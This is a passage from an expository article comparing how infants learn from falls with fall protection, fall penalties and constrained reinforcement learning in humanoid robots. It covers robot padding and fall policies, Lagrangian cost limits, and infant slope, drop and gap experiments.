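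Once the predictor has detected a fall, the protective policy tries to limit the damage. Its main penalty can be written as a cost:

$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i w_i\,[f_i - m_i g]_+ \;+\; 0.3\,\max_i\, w_i\,[f_i - m_i g]_+ .$$

Here $N$ is the number of body parts in contact, $f_i$ is the contact force on part $i$, and $m_i g$ is that part's weight. The brackets with the plus sign set negative values to zero. The first term is an average, which encourages the robot to spread the impact over many parts, and the second penalises the worst single impact. The coefficient $w_i$ is 1,000 for fragile parts such as the head and hands, 1 for the shoulders and shanks, and 0.5 for the torso, thighs and elbows. A newton on the head is therefore penalised as much as 2,000 newtons on the torso. Further penalties discourage excessive forces inside the joints and torques beyond the motors' ratings.

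An agent learning to fall gets very little useful feedback because nearly all the damage happens in a brief moment at the end. Meng and colleagues made learning easier by ending each practice episode after 40 steps. They trained the policy first on random poses just above the ground and then on states that the predictor had flagged during simulated walking. The head or hands hit something in 43% of falls after the first stage alone, and in 0.7% after both.

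In most of its simulated falls, the trained robot pulls in its legs and lowers its pelvis so that its lower body lands first, much as infants do. It sometimes also turns its waist 180 degrees, which infants cannot do. SafeFall reduced the average peak contact force from 4,036 to 1,279 newtons (68.3%) and the peak joint torque by 78.4%, compared with a robot that kept trying to walk as it fell.

These results come from simulation, and the comparison is generous to SafeFall. A simpler option is to switch the joints to damping, so that they resist movement but don't aim for any position. This alone reduced peak contact force to 3,138 newtons. Compared with damping, SafeFall reduced contact force by 59% and joint torque by 57%, which is still a large improvement.

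On the real G1, Meng and colleagues measured a 22.1% reduction in peak impulse compared with damping. Impulse is force multiplied by the time it acts, and it equals the momentum that an impact removes from the body. A longer, softer impact can remove the same momentum with a much lower peak force, so the modest reduction in impulse neither contradicts nor confirms the larger reductions in force. The tests on the real robot included hard cases, such as stepping off a 30-centimetre platform and tripping while running at 3 metres per second.

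Meng and colleagues warn that SafeFall works reliably only on flat or nearly flat ground and can't adequately handle stairs and ledges, where falls often do the worst damage. Infants are similarly vulnerable on stairs and ledges.

### Padding that stiffens on impact

Padding works without any prediction. Wang and colleagues covered the PM01 robot with a material that is soft when pressed slowly but stiffens within a millisecond under a sudden blow. Makers of protective clothing for extreme sports use similar materials. The robot can still bend its joints, and after ten minutes of walking its motors were no hotter than without the pads.

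In a standard test for protective clothing, researchers dropped a 5 kg weight from one metre, which releases 49 joules, slightly more than an infant's whole fall. The peak force was 86.8 kilonewtons on a bare surface, 25.8 with 6 mm of padding and 11.2 with 12 mm, which is 87.1% less than on the bare surface. Such a thin layer helps so much because it increases the stopping distance $d$ in the formula $E/d$. Dividing the energy by the peak force gives the shortest distance in which the weight could have stopped, and this rose from about half a millimetre on the bare surface to over 4 mm with the 12 mm padding. Rubber or silica gel had to be about twice as thick to do as well.

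Infants mostly land on body parts that are already padded, whereas the researchers could add padding to whichever parts the robot lands on. They simulated 1,300 falls caused by pushes, power cuts, obstacles and slips, and found that most impacts were on the outer limbs, the hips and the sides of the torso. The damage on scrapped robots had a similar pattern. The researchers then used simulated impacts to choose the thinnest padding that would keep the pressure on each area below a safe limit.

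The benefit to the whole robot was smaller than the drop test suggests. Median impact pressure on its surface fell by 42%, but the area exposed to more than 10 megapascals shrank from 675 to 143 square centimetres. Even so, the padded robot got through more than 30 falls in a row without visible damage, whereas one or two hard falls without padding cracked its housing, damaged its circuit boards or jammed its motors. The padded robot also survived tumbling down long staircases and a drop of 3 metres, which releases about four times the energy of a fall from standing. The pads also reduced the pressure on whatever the robot hit, including the floor and a punching bag.

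A robot can also learn to use its padding. Wang and colleagues first tried ordinary RL, which failed to find a useful way of falling. They then filmed a person wearing the same pads, transferred the movements to a simulated robot, and rewarded the robot for imitating them and for landing on padded parts such as the forearms. The real robot then fell in a controlled way, with its knees and arms taking most of the impact, but the researchers expect the method to need many more demonstrations to handle a wide range of falls.

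Even on a padded humanoid, the cameras and laser sensors in the head are exposed, because padding would block their view. The head is therefore its weak point, as it is for an infant.

### Getting up again

A fall is a minor setback only if the robot can continue afterwards without help. Two related projects at the University of Michigan have each trained a single policy to try to avoid a fall, soften one that happens, and then stand the robot up. In *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) started from five recordings of people falling and getting up. They reduced each recording to a few key poses and trained the policy to fill in the movements between them, with penalties for hard impacts. On a real G1 robot, the policy stood up in all ten trials on a flat mat and in eight of ten on slippery plastic. The manufacturer's controller succeeded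 in all ten on the mat and seven of ten on the plastic, so the real-world gain in these simple conditions was small.

The simulated impact results are also mixed. Going limp produced the highest forces, and following human poses was clearly better. But the extra training reduced the peak force inside the joints only from about 42 to 41 newtons, with a spread of around 18 newtons in each case. Most of the protection seems to have come from the human demonstrations.

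That policy was blind, but in *Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids*, Azulay, Xu and colleagues (2026) added a depth camera so the robot can choose what to land on and push against. In simulations on several kinds of terrain, it recovered from falls and stayed standing in 90.5% of trials, compared with 71.2% without vision. The researchers also pushed a real G1 towards stairs and off a raised platform, which addresses the main limitation of SafeFall, though they ran only five trials in each setting. In sideways falls and diagonal pushes towards the stairs, the blind robot sometimes got up after an unsafe impact to its upper body, so counting only whether a robot stands up again would miss some of the falls most likely to damage it.

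### Wear and practice

A protected robot can fall more times before it breaks, but it doesn't heal between falls. An infant's bruises heal within days, so the damage from a thousand small impacts over several weeks doesn't necessarily add up. In a robot, each impact can loosen a joint or lengthen a crack, and the next can make that damage worse. Wang and colleagues observed this kind of wear when they repeatedly dropped single joints from a height of one metre. Unprotected joints failed after about 20 drops, while padded ones still worked after more than 40. The tests don't show how many drops a padded joint could survive, and the researchers haven't tested how the material ages or responds to heat and humidity.

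Thirty falls without damage are also few compared with what learning requires. By the rule of three, that record is consistent with a damage rate as high as one in ten falls. The simulated robots that Bohlinger and Peters trained fell about 440 times each. A real robot would need a damage risk of no more than about one in 8,600 per fall to have a 95% chance of surviving that many, even if earlier falls did not weaken it.

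Robots have done most of their practice at falling in simulation, where falls do no damage. A real robot that learned by falling badly would soon break. Simulated practice also gives the robot something like the parachute reflex, a protective reaction that is ready before the robot has to rely on it. But the reaction can only be as good as the simulated impacts, and impacts are hard to simulate. Meng and colleagues found that small overlaps between neighbouring parts of the simulated robot could generate enormous forces that don't exist in reality, so they had to remove these forces from the reward. Otherwise, the policy would have learned to avoid imaginary damage. The gap between simulated and real behaviour, called the *sim-to-real gap*, is a particular problem here because each check on real hardware risks breaking the robot.

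SafeFall's fall predictor is also harder to use on a robot that is still learning to walk, because it depends on the robot's gait. When Meng and colleagues tried SafeFall with a different walking controller, the protective policy still halved the peak contact force compared with damping, without any new training, but the predictor had to be retrained for the new gait. A robot that is learning to walk changes its gait constantly, and a beginner's normal movements may look very much like a skilled walker's falls. The predictor would therefore be least reliable early in training, when nearly all of the falls happen. A fixed tilt threshold, like the 20 degrees at which Azulay and colleagues switched on their policy in the real fall tests, would depend less on gait but could leave the robot less time to react.

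## What a fall teaches, and how heavily a learner should be penalised for it

Bohlinger and Peters gave their robots a fixed penalty for every fall to discourage the movements that led to it. If falls affected infants in the same way, they would presumably walk less after falling, or avoid whatever had tripped them.

### After a fall

Han and Adolph looked for both effects in 563 filmed falls and found neither. According to Ossmy and colleagues' summary, infants went back to playing within two seconds and moved as much after a fall as before it. They also returned to the toys and places involved in their falls. Infants seem indifferent to falling over a longer period too. Adolph and Tamis-LeMonda point out that they willingly give up crawling, at which they are highly skilled, for walking, though they often fall.

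Infants fussed after only about 23 of the filmed falls, so the study can't show much about how they respond to falls that hurt. Comparing their activity before and after a fall would also miss small changes in how they move. An infant might learn from a fall to lift its feet higher and still go straight back to the same toy. The results show that ordinary falls don't discourage infants from walking, but infants may still learn from them.

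Avoidance would often be the wrong lesson to learn from a fall. According to Ossmy and colleagues, most falls outside structured laboratory tasks have internal causes, such as a turn of the head, and they happen in all sorts of places. If an infant blamed the rug, it would avoid the rug and keep falling elsewhere, and if it blamed turning its head, it might stop looking around. A learner that knows something went wrong still has to work out which of its recent actions was responsible. RL researchers call this the *credit-assignment problem*.

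Avoiding something also stops a learner from finding out that it was safe. An infant who overestimates the danger of a low step and stays off it gets no experience that would correct the mistake, whereas one who underestimates the danger will fall and can revise its estimate. When falls do little harm, it is therefore better to err on the side of trying. Liquin and Gopnik (2021) found that children explored more and learned more than adults in a task that involved approaching or avoiding things. When an error would be catastrophic, it is better to err on the side of caution.

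### Falling into foam

Infants can learn to avoid a fall when the same visible thing causes it every time. In *Learning from falling* (Joh and Adolph, 2006), children aged 15, 21, 27, 33 and 39 months and adults walked towards a pit of soft foam. Distinctive visual cues marked the pit, but on the first trial the participants walked into it and fell. Adults typically learned to avoid the pit after one fall. Children in all five age groups needed several trials, though some learned after one fall, and the number who did so rose with age.

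The children learned from their falls even though they showed little distress, but the learning was slow for such a clearly marked hazard. On the trial when they finally avoided falling, they explored the foam much more and tried other ways of getting across.

Adolph's laboratory later tested infants repeatedly between 10.5 and 15 months, as they changed from crawling to walking. The researchers mixed trials at the foam pit with trials on a rigid platform, where the infants didn't fall, so that they could compare each infant's behaviour at the pit with its behaviour on safe ground. Some infants ("pit-avoid") consistently avoided falling, while others ("pit-go") fell in trial after trial and session after session.

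The pit-go infants' movement, exploration and emotional reactions at the pit differed from their behaviour on the platform. The researchers concluded that these infants had learned about the pit at every session but didn't mind falling into it. The usual standard would have counted them as having learned nothing.

An RL agent can separate the same two kinds of knowledge, with a *model* that predicts what an action will lead to and a reward that specifies how good or bad that result is. An agent with a perfect model of the foam will still walk into it if falling carries a smaller penalty than going around. Counting falls is therefore a poor test of whether a learner, human or artificial, can predict them.

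However, the pit-avoid infants improved more from one session to the next, and some of what they had learned as crawlers carried over to walking. The pit-go infants showed neither benefit. This is evidence against the idea that infants always learn best when they disregard falls. But the researchers couldn't assign infants to mind falling or not, and the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as temperament or attention. The benefits also involved a single marked hazard, which it makes sense to learn to avoid.

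### Varying the penalty in simulation

Ideally, an experimenter would have the same infant learn to walk from scratch several times, with a different penalty for falling each time. Ossmy and colleagues did this with a simulated robot, using the simulator from the RoboCup robot-football competition. The robot was loosely modelled on the Nao, a commercial humanoid that is 57 cm tall and weighs 4.5 kg.

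The robot trained on routes that infants had walked. The researchers filmed 75 infants aged 15 months during 20 minutes of free play and traced where each one walked and stopped. They sorted the infants into five groups of 15 according to how varied their walking was. For each group, they then joined four minutes of walking from each infant into a single hour-long path.

The robot trained on one of five paths, with a penalty of 0, 2.5, 5, 10 or 500 for each fall. The standard penalty in earlier work with this robot was 5. After training, the researchers tested the robot for an hour on the same path or one of the other four. They ran each combination of training path, penalty and test path 100 times, for a total of 12,500 simulations.

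The robot earned reward for the distance it covered towards each point on the path, with a bonus for arriving sooner than the infant had. It lost reward for overshooting a place where the infant had stopped and for each fall. The researchers measured how far it walked in the test and how much its *fitness* had improved over an untrained robot's. Fitness was the total reward in the test, with the standard 5 points subtracted for each fall, whatever the fall penalty had been in training.

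Training with no penalty gave the best results on both measures, and a penalty of 500 gave the worst, both on the path where the robot had trained and on new paths. On new paths, penalties of 2.5 and 5 also gave better results than a penalty of 10. The advantage of a lower penalty was usually larger on new paths than on the training path, with a significant difference in eight of ten comparisons for each measure. The evidence for this larger advantage is weaker than it looks, because the ten comparisons all come from the same five penalties and so largely repeat one another, and the smallest of the significant differences in fitness passes the usual 5% threshold only in a one-sided test.

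Surprisingly, the robot trained without a penalty had the best fitness, even though fitness included a penalty. A robot trained with a penalty of 5 and tested on its own path had practised for exactly the score the researchers used to judge it. If training always found the best way of walking for that score, no other penalty could have done better. The penalty must therefore have interfered with the search for a good way of walking.

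One possible reason is that the number of falls varies by chance. A gait that causes two falls on average may cause one in one trial and four in the next. With a penalty of 500, those three extra falls change the score by 1,500 points, so the learning algorithm can easily reject a good gait after an unlucky trial. A high penalty may also rule out some movements before the robot has learned to make them well. Ossmy and colleagues expected this second effect.

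They explain the benefit for infants differently, suggesting that falls with minor consequences keep infants motivated to practise and try new things. This is plausible, but the simulation didn't test it. The robot trained on an hour-long path whatever happened, so falling couldn't make it practise less.

### What the simulation leaves out

The effect of the penalty was also small. The researchers report an $F$ statistic, which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. For distance on the trained path, $F$ was 8.63 with 4 and 2,475 degrees of freedom, so the share of the variation that the penalty explains is

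$$\frac{4F}{4F + 2475} = \frac{34.5}{2509.5} \approx 1.4\%,$$

if one leaves aside the differences between paths. For fitness the share is about 0.7%. No two penalties can have differed in average distance by more than about 0.4 standard deviations of the spread between runs. With so many simulations, even a small effect will show up clearly. The results support zero as the best of the five penalties for this robot, but changing the penalty made much less difference than the chance variation between one run and another.

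Even with a penalty of zero, falling reduced the robot's reward, because the robot earned reward for covering distance on time and a fall interrupted its walking. A robot that walks at half a metre per second and takes four seconds to get up, for example, loses two metres of progress with each fall. The experiment therefore shows that an *additional* penalty didn't help when falling already reduced the reward. An agent that lost nothing by falling might never learn to stay upright, and might even learn to dive towards its target.

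The robot could also walk very slowly before training began, using a program that chose a path for the trunk and then worked out where to place the feet. Training adjusted 24 of the program's settings, such as the length of a step and how high the foot lifts. Bohlinger and Peters's robots, by contrast, had to discover from nothing how to move twelve joints 50 times a second. A penalty that hinders a robot improving an existing gait might help one that doesn't yet have a gait.

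Most importantly for safe exploration, nothing could break and every fall was recoverable, so the results don't show how heavily to penalise a fall that would destroy the robot. Ossmy and colleagues acknowledge that infants' falls differ in severity and suggest that future simulations change the penalty as learning proceeds.

### A trial that let toddlers fall

Researchers can change how many of infants' falls adults prevent, though they can't make the falls more painful. *Precision measurement of rehabilitation interventions* (Skorup, Pierce and colleagues, 2024) analysed a trial of physical therapy for toddlers with cerebral palsy, a movement disorder caused by early brain injury. The trial randomly assigned toddlers to conventional therapy, in which therapists generally prevented falls, or to a programme that let them fall. The analysis covered 37 toddlers and 422 videos of half-hour sessions.

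Toddlers fell 8.6 times per session in the programme that allowed falls and 2.2 times in conventional therapy. The higher rate is about 17 falls an hour, the same as in Adolph's playroom. None of the toddlers was seriously hurt. But those in the programme that allowed falls wore a harness that supported some of their weight, and therapists still stepped in when a child might hit its head. The therapists caught about six falls per session in each group.

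The analysis shows that therapists can safely allow many more falls, but it didn't test whether falling more helped the toddlers learn. Any difference in progress between the groups would be hard to attribute to falls, because the experimental programme also used the harness and encouraged more independent practice. Comparing toddlers within that programme wouldn't isolate the effect of falling either, since those who could already move better tended to fall more.

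### One penalty for two kinds of fall

The case for a low penalty depends on falls doing little harm. If a learner can have both minor falls and catastrophic ones, there may be no single penalty that works for both.

Suppose a robot can stand still, practise on an open floor, or practise near a staircase. Standing still earns nothing. An attempt on the floor earns 10 points, and an attempt near the stairs earns 12, because the robot can practise steps there too. In both places, half of all attempts end in a harmless fall. Near the stairs, one further attempt in 1,000 ends in a fall down the staircase that destroys the robot. If every fall costs $P$ points, the expected scores are

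$$\text{floor: } 10 - 0.5P, \qquad \text{stairs: } 12 - 0.501P.$$

| Penalty per fall | Stand still | Floor | Stairs | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 12 | Stairs |
| 5 | 0 | 7.5 | 9.5 | Stairs |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | Stairs |
| 30 | 0 | −5 | −3.0 | Stand still |
| 3,000 | 0 | −1,490 | −1,491 | Stand still |

No value of the penalty $P$ makes the robot practise on the floor, which would be the sensible choice. When $P$ is below about 24, the robot practises near the stairs, where on average it will destroy itself once in 1,000 attempts. When $P$ is higher, it does not practise at all. The floor is better than the stairs only when $P$ exceeds 2,000, and by then standing still is far better than either.

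The designer can solve this by giving the two kinds of fall separate penalties. If the penalty is 1 point for a harmless fall and $D$ points for a fall down the stairs, the floor is worth 9.5 points and the stairs are worth $11.5 - D/1000$, so the robot will choose the floor whenever $D$ is above 2,000.

But that threshold depends on the odds and the rewards. If the stairs were ten times less dangerous, $D$ would have to exceed 20,000 to keep the robot away. If practising there earned 120 points, a penalty of 5,000 would no longer be enough, even though the danger was the same. When a designer adds penalties to reward, a large enough reward can always outweigh them.

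### Limits in place of penalties

The alternative is to set a limit on how much harm the policy may do and let the agent earn as much reward as it can within that limit. The standard formulation is the *constrained Markov decision process*, which Wendl and colleagues use and trace to a 1999 work by Altman. At each step, the agent receives a cost $c_t$ as well as a reward $r_t$. The task is to find the policy $\pi$ that achieves

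$$\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d,$$

where $J_r(\pi)$ is the expected total reward from the introduction, $d$ is the budget, and

$$J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big]$$

is the same sum for costs. Wendl and colleagues point out that keeping the two apart prevents the agent from achieving a high score through harmful behaviour, which is a form of reward hacking.

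Many algorithms solve this problem by turning the limit back into a penalty that adjusts itself. They use the *Lagrangian*,

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0,$$

where the number $\lambda$ is called a *multiplier*. While $\lambda$ stays fixed, $\lambda d$ is a constant, so the agent is simply maximising reward minus a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of cost. After each round of training, the algorithm changes the penalty:

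$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\big).$$

Here $\eta$ is a small step size. The penalty rises when the policy goes over budget and falls when it stays under. The designer chooses the acceptable amount of harm, and the algorithm searches for the penalty that will produce it.

In the staircase example, each attempt can be treated as an episode, with the 1-point penalty kept for harmless falls and a cost of 1 given only to the destruction of the robot. If the budget $d$ is one in 10,000 per attempt, the algorithm should settle on a multiplier $\lambda$ of around 2,000, the value at which the floor and the stairs are equally attractive. If the reward near the stairs rose to 120, the multiplier would rise to 110,000 and the permitted risk would stay the same, whereas a fixed penalty wouldn't adjust.

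The designer can also limit harmless falls, by giving them their own cost, budget and multiplier:

$$L = J_r - \lambda_{\text{fall}}\,(J_{\text{fall}} - d_{\text{fall}}) - \lambda_{\text{cat}}\,(J_{\text{cat}} - d_{\text{cat}}).$$

The limit on harmless falls can then be high, so the robot can practise freely, while the limit on catastrophes stays very low. If all falls counted towards a single limit, the original problem would return, because thousands of harmless falls would outweigh the rare catastrophe in the total.

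The algorithm also can't learn to raise the multiplier until it has observed some costs. Suppose $\lambda$ starts at zero, the algorithm updates it after every attempt, and each destroyed robot raises it by 100. At least 20 robots would have to fall down the stairs before the penalty reached 2,000. Starting with a huge multiplier doesn't help if the agent estimates the cost of falling at zero, because the multiplied cost is still zero. These falls are acceptable in a simulator, but a robot learning on real hardware needs some estimate of the danger before it acts. The method of Wendl and colleagues relies on a cautious policy that the designers supply in advance.

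### What an average limit allows

If a constraint allows a small risk of catastrophe, a reward-maximising agent will take risks up to that limit whenever doing so raises its average reward. In the staircase example, always practising on the floor carries no risk and earns 9.5 points per attempt. But the stairs cause a disaster once in 1,000 attempts, so a limit of one in 10,000 lets the robot use them one time in ten. The best policy under the constraint is therefore to accept that risk of destruction, because it raises the average by 0.2 points, to 9.7.

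Keeping to this limit also doesn't make a disaster unlikely overall. At a risk of one in 10,000 per episode, the chance of avoiding catastrophe over 100,000 episodes is only one in 22,000.

Even within a single episode, the risk of a rare disaster can be hidden by a limit on expected cost if costs of different sizes are added together. One policy might cause 25 stumbles, each with a cost of 1. Another might cause none but have a one in 1,000 chance of an accident with a cost of 25,000. Both have an expected cost of 25, so they count as equally safe under the limit.

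Discounting can make matters worse, because the factor $\gamma^t in J_c$ gives less weight to later costs. If $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the robot acts 50 times a second, a catastrophe ten seconds into the episode has a weight of $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7% of its weight at the start. Such discounting may be reasonable for reward, but destroying the robot is just as bad after ten seconds as at the start. A designer can avoid the problem by leaving costs undiscounted or by choosing a $\gamma$ much closer to 1.

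Setting the catastrophe budget to zero would keep the example robot off the stairs, but few real policies have exactly zero risk, and if none does, the problem has no solution. Another option is to limit the probability of any catastrophe during the whole of learning:

$$\Pr(\text{at least one catastrophe in } N \text{ episodes}) \le \delta.$$

This is closer to what a designer usually wants. It still doesn't rule out a catastrophe, but it makes the designer decide what probability of one to accept over the robot's whole training.

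### Which errors infants take seriously

Infants also seem to treat some errors as much more serious than others. John Franchak and Adolph tested this with 32 infants aged 17 months, as Jarrett (2012) describes in *Toddlers don't take the risk of entrapment seriously*. The infants stood on a raised table and decided whether to go through gaps of different widths. For half of them, the gap was between two surfaces, and they risked getting stuck. For the others, it was between a wall and the edge of the table, and they risked falling off.

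Infants who risked getting stuck did so on more than 80% of trials, while those who risked falling did so on only 21%. Both groups lined up their bodies and felt the gap with their hands, and the gap that infants got stuck in, which had a surface on each side, should if anything have been easier to judge. The most likely explanation is that infants can judge their own width well enough but take care only when they mind the consequence. An experimenter who had tested only the first group would have concluded that 17-month-olds can't tell whether they fit through a gap.

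Infants seem to have a separate penalty for falling off an edge, which they don't apply to falls on the floor or to getting stuck. They are wrong to treat getting stuck as harmless, since Franchak and Adolph point out that entrapment is a leading cause of accidental injury in infants. Experience didn't seem to teach them otherwise, as infants who had got stuck in everyday life, including a boy who once got his head stuck in a training potty, did no better in the test.

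Infants' caution also doesn't seem to depend on how far they could fall. *Toddlers are afraid of falling but not of heights* (Jarrett, 2013) describes infants of 11 to 14 months who were wary of falling from a height but showed no sign of becoming more anxious as the drop got deeper. A rule that treats every large drop as equally bad could still keep an infant safe if the infant recognises which drops it can't manage. Novice walkers often don't. The ones who walked straight over a 90-centimetre edge had judged drops well as crawlers, but Adolph and Tamis-LeMonda explain that new walkers can't yet tell what is possible in an upright posture.

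## How infants learn which ground is too risky

To tell whether an infant has misjudged a drop, researchers need to know how large a drop that infant can manage. The largest drop that a 12-month-old crawler can get down safely ranges from 6 to 23 cm, according to *Decisions at the Brink* (Karasik, Tamis-LeMonda and Adolph, 2016), so a 15 cm drop that one infant can manage easily would make another fall. Adolph and her collaborators built adjustable obstacles to test each infant just above and just below its own limit.

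### Finding each infant's limit

The slope apparatus is a raised walkway whose middle section tilts from 0 to 50 degrees. Infants can fall further on steeper slopes, from about 6 cm at 4 degrees to 70 cm at 50 degrees. In the drop-off apparatus, a hydraulic lift lowers the landing platform 1 cm at a time to create a vertical drop of up to 90 cm. In other experiments the researchers slide the two platforms apart to make a gap, or join them with bridges of different widths.

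In *Locomotor Experience and Use of Social Information Are Posture Specific*, Adolph, Tamis-LeMonda and colleagues (2008) used a *staircase procedure* to find each infant's limit on slopes. Adults at the far end called to the infant and offered toys and cereal. Each trial lasted up to 30 seconds and ended in a safe descent, a fall or a refusal. Sliding down counted as a refusal to crawl or walk. The first slope was 4 degrees. The experimenter made the slope 6 degrees steeper after each success and 4 degrees shallower after two unsuccessful trials in a row. The limit was the steepest slope that the infant managed on at least two of three trials, and the procedure ended once the infant had failed or refused on most trials at the next three steeper settings. This took 33 trials on average. The researchers then tested the infants on slopes 10 degrees steeper and 10 degrees shallower than their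 limits.

An experimenter walks beside the infant and catches it when it falls, which might encourage recklessness. But Karasik and colleagues point out that infants tested over many weeks became more cautious. Burnay, Cordovil and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Specific Locomotor Experiences on Infants' Avoidance Behaviour*, still object that it is hard to know how infants would behave without an adult so close.

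A more serious weakness is that the staircase treats refusals and falls alike. An infant who could walk down a 24-degree slope but refuses anything steeper than 18 degrees is given a limit of 18, which makes the infant's judgment look perfect. Adolph and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure underestimates the ability of infants who never fall. Adolph and Tamis-LeMonda's report that experienced crawlers can tell safe slopes from risky ones to within 2 degrees, and safe drops from risky ones to within 1 cm, may therefore somewhat overstate the infants' accuracy. This bias can't explain reckless behaviour, because infants who fall reveal their limits.

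### Ability as a success curve

An *affordance* is what a given body can do in a given place, such as whether this infant can walk down this slope. Researchers have usually treated affordances as a matter of yes or no, with a fixed line between possible and impossible. Franchak and Adolph, in *Affordances as Probabilistic Functions*, propose a curve instead, because an infant may get down a slope on one attempt and fall on the next. For a slope of angle $x$, one such curve is

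$$P(\text{success} \mid x) = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape. The angle at which the infant succeeds half the time is $\mu$, and $\sigma$ sets how gradually success turns into failure. If $\mu$ is 20 degrees and $\sigma$ is 4, the infant succeeds on 84% of attempts at 16 degrees, 16% at 24 degrees and 2% at 28 degrees. For a new walker even this curve may be too optimistic, since it approaches 100% on gentle slopes and a novice sometimes falls on flat ground.

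Franchak and Adolph fitted curves to data from 178 infants aged 10 to 18 months in six slope studies. Walking experience accounted for 60% of the variation in $\mu$, while age accounted for 41%. Neither was related to $\sigma$. Practice therefore moves the curve towards steeper slopes without making it sharper, and an extra 8 degrees is as hard for an experienced walker as for a novice.

On this view, an infant with good judgement can still fall, because some slopes worth trying carry a real chance of failure. The curve also shows that the staircase procedure gives only a rough estimate of an infant's limit, because a slope on which the infant succeeds half the time has an even chance of passing a two-out-of-three test. Researchers can be much surer that an infant has made a mistake when it walks onto a slope far beyond its limit.

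### Experienced crawlers and novice walkers

Novice walkers try to walk over drops that are too large for them. Kretch and Adolph (2012), in *Cliff or Step?*, tested 16 experienced crawlers and 17 novice walkers, all 12 months old, and 18 experienced walkers aged 18 months. The crawlers and experienced walkers went over drops they could manage and refused larger ones. The novices walked over both, and on half of the trials with a 90 cm drop, they walked over the edge even though the drop was deeper than they were tall. Since the novices and crawlers were the same age, age can't explain the difference between them.

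Adolph and colleagues tested 26 crawlers and 25 walkers on slopes. The crawlers had been crawling for three and a half months on average. The walkers had been walking for about five weeks and had about as much crawling experience as the crawlers. When their mothers encouraged them, the crawlers attempted only slopes within their abilities, while the walkers stepped onto the 50-degree slope on 75% of trials. The walkers still attempted that slope on more than half of the trials when their mothers discouraged them.

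The researchers excluded 20 crawlers but only 6 walkers, nearly all for fussiness. The remaining crawlers may therefore have been unusually calm or cooperative, and other crawlers may not judge slopes as well. But this wouldn't explain why so many walkers stepped onto an impossible slope.

Novices also fail to adjust how they walk. *Change in action* (Gill, Adolph and Vereijken, 2009) followed infants as they learned to walk down slopes. *What Infants Know and What They Do* (Franchak and Adolph, 2012) summarises the results. Novices sometimes braked and sometimes ran recklessly to the bottom, whether the slope was easy or hard. Over the following weeks, they learned to take slower, smaller steps on steeper slopes.

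### Starting again with each posture

The novices in these comparisons had all crawled for months, but that experience had not taught them to recognize a dangerous edge when walking. In the 1990s, Adolph tested the same infants repeatedly on slopes as they learned to crawl and then to walk. In their first weeks of crawling, they plunged headfirst down slopes too steep to crawl down. By their last weeks of crawling, they slid down the risky slopes or stayed at the top. When they began to walk, they went straight over the same slopes. Their errors declined again with practice, but no faster than they had during crawling.

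The same new walkers could, within minutes, avoid descending a 36-degree slope when the experimenter started them on their hands and knees and fall when she started them on their feet. But Adolph and Tamis-LeMonda report that infants placed on their hands and knees at the top of a steep slope stood up, walked over the edge and fell on about half of the trials.

The same thing happens when infants go from sitting to crawling. Adolph's *Specificity of Learning* (2000) tested 19 nine-month-olds as they reached for toys across a gap 76 cm deep. They had been sitting for 104 days on average but crawling for only 45. At gaps beyond their limits, they fell on 19% of trials when sitting and 61% when crawling. Six attempted every gap when crawling, including one 90 cm wide, which Adolph describes as "tantamount to crawling into thin air". In a second experiment with 17 other infants, eight fell into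 the widest gap when crawling but avoided it when sitting. The experimenter stood ready to catch the infants in both postures, so reliance on her can't explain the difference.

Adolph proposes that infants learn how far they can sway before they lose their balance. This limit differs between postures because the body pivots around the hips when sitting, the wrists when crawling and the ankles when walking. Each posture also uses different muscles to restore balance and gives a different view of the ground. Knowing that they can lean 25 cm forwards while sitting therefore helps infants little when they crawl.

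The infants learned little from falling. After a first fall at a given gap, they tried the same gap again on 88% of the next trials, although most fussed slightly when they fell. Weekly practice on laboratory slopes also made little difference. Infants of the same age and experience behaved similarly without it, and none of the infants had encountered slopes outside the laboratory. Their judgement improved with ordinary crawling and walking on safe ground.

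Infants can learn that a slope is too steep without falling down it. An infant who keeps its balance on a living-room floor learns about its own stability, and can later apply that knowledge to a slope it has never seen. Memorising particular slopes wouldn't help for long, because an infant's body and skills change so quickly that a slope can be too risky one week and safe the next. However, what an infant learns about its stability applies only to the posture in which it learned it, and a new walker has had little time to learn about its stability while walking.

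Not all the evidence suggests that infants start learning afresh when they begin to walk. In the foam-pit experiments, infants who avoided the pit carried over some of what they had learned as crawlers. Burnay and colleagues also found signs of transfer when they tested 58 crawlers and 44 walkers at a real 75 cm drop, using a harness instead of a catcher and giving each infant only one trial. Walkers with more crawling experience were more likely to avoid the edge, but walking experience made no detectable difference.

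Burnay and colleagues suggest that long practice at crawling helps infants adjust their judgement more quickly once they walk. Their design usefully resembles a first encounter with an unfamiliar drop, without dozens of warm-up trials in which crossing is a game. But they didn't control how long each infant crawled, and infants who crawl for longer may differ in other ways, such as being older when they start to walk. Adolph's repeated tests of the same infants are stronger evidence that new walkers make errors they had stopped making as crawlers. Crawling practice may still shorten the period in which new walkers make these errors.

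### The chance of a fall and the harm it would do

The risk of a fall depends on how likely it is and how serious the injury would be. A sensible adult might walk along a narrow plank 20 cm above a lawn but not along the same plank between two roofs. To test whether infants make this distinction, Kretch and Adolph varied the likelihood and the severity of a fall separately. As Jarrett describes the experiment, 37 infants aged 14 months had the chance to cross a 76 cm gap on bridges of different widths. The drop below was either 17 cm, about knee height, or 71 cm, nearly their full height.

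On narrower bridges the infants hesitated, felt their way and refused to cross more often. But they behaved the same way above the shallow drop as above the deep one, and so did 11-month-old crawlers in a second experiment. The infants could evidently see the difference in depth, because those who refused a bridge would climb down into the shallow drop but not the deep one. They could have made that choice without any idea of how much a fall would hurt, since the deep drop was also much harder to climb down.

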